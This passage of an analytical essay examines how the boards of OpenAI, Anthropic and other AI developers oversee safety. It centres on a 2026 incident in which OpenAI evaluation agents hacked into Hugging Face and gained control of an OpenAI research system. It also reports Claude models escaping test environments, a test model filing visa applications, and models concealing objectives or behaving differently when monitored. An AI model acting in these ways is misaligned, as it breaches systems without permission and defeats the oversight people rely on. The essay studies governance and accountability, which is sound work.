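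On the public evidence, staff underreacted, though the full record might show that the activity looked more trivial in June than it does now. OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes Cris Thomas of the security firm Semgrep, who was harsher and blamed the humans who decided "it was safe to keep running after the warning signs started flashing".

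OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Boeing and SolarWinds had to work out how to fix the dangers that Boeing's engineers and SolarWinds's staff had warned about, whereas OpenAI only had to extend an existing precaution to a test designed to bring out dangerous behaviour.

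### Who found out first

Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, stopped the activity on their own systems, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. About 700 agents had taken part, according to Not For Private Gain, and they had copied several private code repositories. OpenAI's alert came three days after the announcement and concerned its own network, where agents were gaining control of a research system.

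In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for OpenAI's network, but a casual reader could think OpenAI had caught the intrusion before the victim did. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its role within a day of making the connection, whereas Marriott had taken eleven days to announce its breach.

### When the committee heard

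OpenAI said in a statement dated 21 July that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident and that the company was regularly briefing it on new controls. OpenAI updated that page several times, so this passage may have been added later. But on 24 July Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson describing the committee's oversight of the review. The committee was therefore involved within four days of OpenAI discovering whose systems its models had entered.

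Nothing public shows whether anyone told the safety committee about the sighting in late May, the advice of 27 June or the security incident of 5 July, or whether the committee had any say in restarting the evaluations. In its August summary, OpenAI attributes none of those decisions to the committee. In September, Not For Private Gain asked for an account of how OpenAI had kept the committee informed.

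It seems more likely that the committee did not know. The leaders handling the July outage had not heard about the message board, so the part-time directors are unlikely to have heard about it either. If so, the directors did not underreact to a warning, and the failure lay in the reporting system, as at SolarWinds. They would then be responsible for not having demanded earlier that managers report such incidents. If somebody did brief them on 5 July, they would have to explain why they let the tests restart two days later. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing when the committee was told.

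### The pause and the new rules

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. On 26 August it reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it conducted smaller tests. According to Not For Private Gain, it restarted that run on 28 August. The short interval does not prove that OpenAI rushed, because the smaller tests may have been going on for weeks, but outsiders could not check what evidence led it to restart.

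OpenAI soon released its next model, Astra, in early September, after designating it as having critical cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its framework. A Chinese news item, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported that the committee had the final say over Astra, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his views. Approving Astra may have been the committee's most important decision of the year. The committee may have had good grounds, but Kolter, its chair, did not explain them publicly.

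OpenAI's new rules directly address what went wrong. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that give tools to models at or above a certain capability. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June.

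The published summary of these changes covers staff but doesn't include a deadline for telling the committee about an incident. Setting one, as Boeing did for incident reports, would take OpenAI little effort and would matter most for internal models, which the committee may not otherwise hear about.

The *Financial Times* reported that in July, the month of the intrusion, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

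### A director who put a number on the risk

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests, helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

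In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) argued that the danger was now acute. AI systems may soon be able to do AI research by themselves, which could speed up progress enormously. Companies also train their models to seek reward, and recent incidents suggest that this can lead models to undermine human control. He thinks that if people build superintelligence without more reliable alignment methods, they will permanently lose control of it, and most people could then die.

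He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. This implies a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. He stressed that the numbers were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model. They also cover the whole industry, so OpenAI could remove only part of the risk by stopping.

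Christiano, who now sits on the committee, has published a risk estimate far higher than most industries would tolerate, and he does not think OpenAI is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. No other director in the cases above put a similar assessment on record before the outcome. Anyone who later judges the committee's decisions can compare them with his estimate. He invited such scrutiny by writing that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

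He has only one vote on the committee. Other directors may also leave the questions to him, though that seems a smaller danger here than on most boards, since Kolter is an expert too.

### Three dismissals

The committee also depends on employees willing to report problems. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the intrusion for OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

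OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust their work required. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct, gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the intrusion. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.

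Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. They say that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked IT to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. Balesni says he talked to board members and senior executives about his work with outside groups. All three deny leaking a story about Astra to the press.

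The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an employee can break a rule about information while doing a job that requires sharing it, especially if the rule is new. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the three dismissals were fair. Even if they were, they could affect other employees. Tasha McCauley had learned of the test in India only through an employee's chance question, and such conversations will become rarer if employees now think they could lose their jobs for talking to the wrong person. The anonymous hotline that the board set up in 2024 helps only if employees trust it.

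The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups, to keep its models' reasoning readable and to honour Altman's September promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced its first group of embedded assessors, from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's inclusion addresses one of the fears expressed in the letter, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR.

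The access is narrower than Altman had suggested. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. This reply is fair for a pilot, but the late-May warning came from a team whose observation never reached the right people, and a list of approved employees may not include the next such team.

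### Too few staff and too many shared directors

Critics argue that the committee is too weak to use the powers it has. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony seven months later weakened that objection, but two more specific criticisms remain.

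The safety committee has no staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive. When Musk's lawyers asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, about safety researchers at the nonprofit, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety".

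OpenAI can answer that the committee meets its safety and security teams regularly and that the restructuring agreement entitles the Foundation to use the company's staff. The contract for this support is not public, so the committee may have more help than critics know about. It also has far more expertise than most boards. But employees on loan from the company still depend on Altman's executives for their careers, and October's dismissals will have reminded them of that. Kolter and Christiano both have other work. Part-time directors could hardly have asked in June why agents kept reaching the internet unless somebody had first told them about it, but a few analysts who answered to the committee could have.

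The other charge is that the two boards overlap too much. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, all except Kolter and Christiano. The agreement required a second director who was not on the company's board within a year, and Christiano's appointment met that deadline by about six weeks. The *Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move. The timing supports some suspicion, but publicity was probably not the only motive, because the company could have found a director less likely to say that it was not on track.

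One advantage of sharing directors is that the Foundation's board knows what the company's board knows. On safety, the law also gives shared directors the same duty in both roles. But most of them spend part of their time trying to make the company succeed, and that goal is hard to set aside when they discuss safety. If the Foundation and the company disagree about how much staff support the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board has the final word, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Some also have outside interests. Not For Private Gain notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

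The committee is limited less by the overlap than by its lack of staff. Its chair is independent of the company's board, and it can halt a release even if the company's directors disagree. However, the full Foundation board appoints the committee's members and could change its authority after notifying the attorneys general, so the committee would need that board's continuing support if it stopped a very profitable model.

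The company's first annual report on its mission could have answered many of these questions. Not For Private Gain had expected it around late October 2026 and asked OpenAI to disclose in it when the committee had delayed a model, what staff the committee had and how it had learned of incidents. OpenAI appears not to have published the report by early December. The agreement requires one "at least annually" without naming a date, so OpenAI may not consider it late. Outsiders may get answers from investigators first. According to the *Report Card*, California's attorney general is examining the intrusion, and in October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents.

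## Anthropic: a trust that appoints directors and founders who hold the votes

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, protects its mission less directly, through a trust whose members choose most of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. The founders control most of the ordinary votes, and investors who bought shares when the company went public in November 2026 have almost no say. This arrangement makes it harder for investors to push directors into ignoring a danger, but leaves unclear who could stop a dangerous release that the chief executive wanted.

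### Seven directors and two sets of votes

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). They made it a public benefit corporation. Under the rules described in the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1* (Anthropic, 2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's rule is stricter on safety and security, where its directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all.

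Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate money from votes:

| Holder | What the shares allow | What they do not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | Voting on general shareholder matters, or any share of profits |
| The founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | Electing the trust's four directors, or any share of profits |
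| Public investors and other ordinary holders (Class A) | A share of profits and 49.9% of general votes | Outvoting the founders when the founders agree |
| Amazon, Google and other partners (Class N) | A share of profits | Voting, except where the law requires it |
| Employees (Class E) | Votes on a few limited matters | Any share of profits |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. His influence over shareholder votes therefore comes from the single Class F share, which he controls with the six other founders. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote this share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The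 share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

On paper, Amodei is much easier to dismiss than Mark Zuckerberg is at Meta. The trust's four directors could outvote the other three, and the founders could not use the Class F share to replace those four. But the trust's majority may be less secure than it looks. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a Future Shock newsletter article on the final prospectus, notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

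### Who the trustees are and what they may see

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees now choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and Anthropic has said they consult the company on these choices. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

One of the trust's five seats was empty at the time of the offering. The four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None has made a career of AI safety. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes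 that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

This criticism is fair. Although the trustees don't need to test models themselves, they need to choose directors who can question the people who do, and the interviews about cybersecurity suggest that non-experts often fail to see why such expertise matters.

When Anthropic introduced the trust, it promised the trustees notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but it didn't mention a right to see the test results for a particular model. The company's 2025 safety policy went further, requiring executives who decided that a powerful new model could go ahead to share the decision and the supporting report with the board and the trust before moving forward. Anthropic said when Bernanke joined that trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions.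 To give useful advice, they have to hear about a problem while the decision is still open.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes several ways to amend the trust. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, which the trust's designers called a failsafe. The required supermajority grows over time.

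According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If that is right, Anthropic has given a formal vote to the kind of group that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when employees had to threaten to resign to bring Sam Altman back. Anthropic's employees, many of whom own ordinary shares, could side with the founders without risking their jobs. The power could also be useful, since self-selecting trustees might drift from the mission or choose badly, and someone would need to be able to correct them.

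### A dangerous capability, one week before release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model next Monday, and today its testers find that the model can guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The existing safeguards might block requests for this help, but testing them properly would take a month, and a competitor is about to launch a similar model.

The testers tell their managers. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting the staff who report them, but a frightening test result is not necessarily a breach. Until February 2026, the testers could point to a public promise not to deploy such a model without adequate safeguards. They can still argue for a delay, but no published rule clearly gives them the power to order one.

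The decision then reaches Amodei. The 2025 policy left such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that two of the founders have held in turn. Amodei can clearly stop the release, but if he goes ahead, the testers have no clear right to make him take the question to the board.

Directors can order a delay because Delaware law puts a company's business under their direction. It is less certain whether anyone has to ask them. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. If both wanted to proceed, four of the other five directors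 would have to vote for a delay at a full meeting.

The trustees might hear of the result from a director, or from the executives' report if the 2025 practice continues. Their advice would probably carry weight, but they could not give orders, because the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop the release against the board's wishes, they would have to remove directors, find replacements who favoured a delay and get the new board to meet, all within a week. Because this power is so slow and drastic, it works better as a threat, or as a way to change the board after a disaster, than as a way to stop one release.

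Public shareholders could not intervene, and the employees' special votes do not directly cover releases. Amodei would therefore make the decision unless enough directors heard about the result and insisted on making it themselves.

He might well choose to wait. In a letter that accompanied the prospectus, the founders wrote that Anthropic keeps the option to move more slowly for safety, even if that puts it at a competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that they gave the example of a model they had held back from wide release because of its hacking ability. This is good evidence that the executives will sometimes give up revenue for safety. We learn little from it about the board, whose most important test would come when the executives wanted to release a model and the directors had reason to refuse.

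Anthropic could close most of these gaps with one rule requiring that the testers' finding reach every director within a day, as Boeing's incident reports are meant to, and that the board approve the release before it proceeds.

### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Many are common ones, such as competition and regulation. But Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

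Some of the warnings concern the company's ability to notice problems. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic's models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported that models can also recognize when someone is monitoring them. This creates a new kind of filtered information for directors, because an honest executive could pass on every test result and still mislead the board if the model had behaved differently during the test.

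The company also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This closely resembles the problem Shavell described, although Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion when its first day of trading ended. Insurers often require customers to take precautions as a condition of coverage, but they can't impose that condition if they won't cover the risk.

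Anthropic was less definite about putting its mission ahead of profit. It told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to keep releasing new models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible. He may be right about the tone, but the warnings could matter in court. Now that the company has published them, its directors could hardly deny that catastrophic misuse or loss of control is a mission-critical risk. A plaintiff would still have to prove bad faith, and a model release that broke no binding rule would probably count as business risk.

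### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic gave up that general commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. Those plans include a roadmap of safety goals, a series of risk reports, and provision for outside review. A separate appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

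The company mainly argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to study the most capable models. The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards.

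Under the 2025 policy, the board had to approve any change in consultation with the trust, so the directors were responsible for the decision and the trustees had a right to be heard but no veto. Neither body has said publicly what it asked or whether anyone objected. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in the same month, but did not appoint Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, until April. The decision also came before the public offering, so Anthropic's new shareholders did not cause it, though competition for customers and private investment may have.

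GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, gave a mixed assessment in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. GovAI preferred honesty about the company's constraints to promises the company would not keep. It also welcomed the roadmap and the risk reports, though both rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

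Anthropic's directors knew about the danger and changed the policy deliberately. If the change was a mistake, better reports would not have prevented it. The argument about competitors has some force, because one company's pause removes only part of the risk. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none of them will pause. A promise made in advance also gives directors something to enforce when a launch is close and a delay would be expensive. Without one, they have to argue for the delay from scratch, against executives who know more than they do. The replacement policy is also easy to rewrite. Anthropic had revised it four more times by July, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

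### The break with former allies

On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they cannot all have wanted the same remedy. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

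The prospectus supports the charge about self-improvement. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI improve the next generation of AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on this kind of development, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions, but his account shows how much trust the company has lost among people who once supported it.

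An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The reply does not address the February decision. Amodei's proposals for legislation address it more directly, because a law would also bind competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. He also proposed letting the government block risky training and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In the release example, evaluators inside the company could give someone outside management a chance to see the testers' result before Monday.

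David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use regulation to its own advantage. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already doubted that an earlier, leaked draft of Anthropic's bill was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state legislation. He also notes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. Waiting for the rest of the industry is reasonable for an expensive restriction on training, but it is a weaker excuse for not giving Anthropic's own board a clear power over releases, which would cost little and need no competitor's agreement.

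### Independence without a direct brake

The best argument for Anthropic's design is that the people who choose most of its directors cannot profit from a risky decision. A director who delays a model need not fear that investors will vote them out, and the founders' votes block a hostile takeover. Fortune quoted law professor Jesse Fried as saying OpenAI might ask to modify its agreement with the attorneys general if its structure hurt its valuation. Anthropic kept its own structure through its share offering and still sold the shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78.

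Still, the trust's freedom from investors is useful only if the trustees use it. There is no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director or opposed management over a model. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also questioned the trustees' independence, because the company chose the original ones. Four trustees who have other jobs and depend on the company for most of what they know could easily become a friendly advisory group. They do have one regular opportunity to disagree in public, since Anthropic (2026) gave them the closing commentary in its report on its public benefit purpose, which it plans to publish every year.

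The founders' influence is harder to judge. They know the technology, and several have worked on its dangers for years, so they may take a warning more seriously than outside directors would. But they also run the company and elect three directors. If they underestimate a danger, the main internal check on them is the trust, which they may be able to overrule with employees' help.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share offering to put increasing pressure on this structure. That pressure comes from financial commitments as well as votes. According to Zinner, Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The offering and a private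 share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model for months. A pause of several years would be much harder to survive, even if every trustee and director supported it.

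## New pledges and laws that assign AI safety to boards

No published rule at Anthropic clearly requires executives to report a dangerous test result to the directors. On 29 September 2026 its chief executive signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which would partly fill this gap. In it, six companies agreed that an independent committee of each board would receive reports on the safety of their most capable models. The accord is voluntary, whereas California, New York and the European Union have passed binding laws on such models. Those laws mostly give directors fewer tasks than the accord does, but they could do more to make directors liable for ignoring a warning.

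### Four layers of control

President Trump published the two-page accord, signed by Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Musk as signing for xAI, while later reports name SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

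The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino. First, companies should have controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an external auditor or evaluator should test the controls independently. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and should make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

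Recent incidents explain the emphasis on hacking. Besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

This design would give a board committee three sources of information, whereas OpenAI's safety committee gets most of its information from the managers it oversees. A fault that one source leaves out may appear in another. For example, OpenAI was not running its automated monitors on the hacking tests that led to the intrusion. An auditor who asked which activities the monitors covered could have found that out in June without knowing about the agents' message board.

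The committee also has to act on what it hears. Boeing's directors satisfied the court by monitoring stamping violations, even though the violations were not falling. Read literally, the accord would require a committee to keep pressing until they fell.

### Deadlines without definitions

The companies set no dates in September, but on 3 December they agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

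Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. Trump preferred "morally binding", the phrase in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

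The task force's leaders used sterner language in October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, warning that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. But Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. The administration could still punish a company informally, for instance when it awards contracts, though that would depend more on politics than on the company's safety record.

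The accord leaves several important terms undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who may audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does omit these points. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the December deadline is for hiring an auditor, not finishing an audit, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover.

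The December wording may also have weakened the second layer. In September the internal team's job was to check the company's monitoring, but the December commitment is to form a team that monitors model safety. If one team does both, it will be checking its own work.

The January meeting also has a narrow purpose, which is to review compliance with the accord. Directors can do this by checking that the company has a team, an auditor and some standards. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to train or release is much harder, and the accord gives the committee no power to stop either.

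In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) still calls the framework "in many ways a positive step", but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg described it to reporters as a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. These views can be reconciled, because the accord could leave directors better informed even though it does little to change what companies want.

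### Boards with other businesses to oversee

OpenAI can assign the January review to its Safety and Security Committee, although that committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. Anthropic cannot assign it to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trustees are not directors, so it will need a committee of independent directors. At the other four companies, directors divide their attention between frontier AI and other large businesses.

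Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most suitable committee on paper. In 2025 it settled a derivative suit over its antitrust troubles by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. Such a committee should have more time for AI than one that also supervises the accounts. But antitrust will take up much of its agenda, and in 2024 Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. The founders hold just over half the votes, and the proposal failed.

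Meta has an audit and risk oversight committee, whose members Zuckerberg can replace. Its privacy committee is a better model because he cannot remove its members on his own. Meta could give a similar committee responsibility for AI, but the accord does not require companies to protect committee members from removal, so Zuckerberg would have to limit his own control without a regulator forcing him to.

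Nvidia mainly sells chips that other companies use to train their models, though it also trains its own. Its board has the three usual committees, for audit, pay and nominations. The audit committee already oversees cybersecurity and is the most likely to be given AI, as audit committees have been at many other large companies. Huang owns only a few percent of Nvidia, and each share carries one vote, so Nvidia's directors are freer to disagree with him than Meta's are with Zuckerberg.

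SpaceX's directors oversee a business in which a technical failure can kill astronauts. That experience may help them take engineers' warnings seriously, but it does not teach them how to test whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. Musk also controls most of the company's votes, so an independent audit committee that received safety reports would have little power to act on them if he disagreed.

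### What the binding laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

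New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties, and developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
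|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on risk, and an anonymous channel | No special protection | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of the company's policy |
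| Role of directors | Receive whistleblowers' reports each quarter | Left to the company | A board committee or another independent body oversees risk |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The EU code has the most detailed rules on management. Besides the oversight body, it assigns responsibility for each risk to senior managers, support and monitoring to an executive who doesn't run the core business, and assurance to someone such as a head of internal audit. But companies may adapt these arrangements to the risks their models pose, and they face penalties for breaking the AI Act, not the code.

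California's whistleblower rule is narrower but bypasses more of the people who filter information. Large developers must share reports from the anonymous channel, and their responses, with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. If OpenAI's staff had used such a channel in May to report the agents' message board, the directors should have seen the report by the end of the summer. That would have been too late to prevent the intrusion, but it would not have depended on a chance conversation.

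The same law protects risk staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues who have authority over them or the power to investigate. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR, which he says OpenAI dismissed him for, would not clearly qualify for protection.

SB 53 also requires developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law does not require executives to give the same summary to the board, though any director could ask for a copy.

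### How an ignored warning could become a breach of duty

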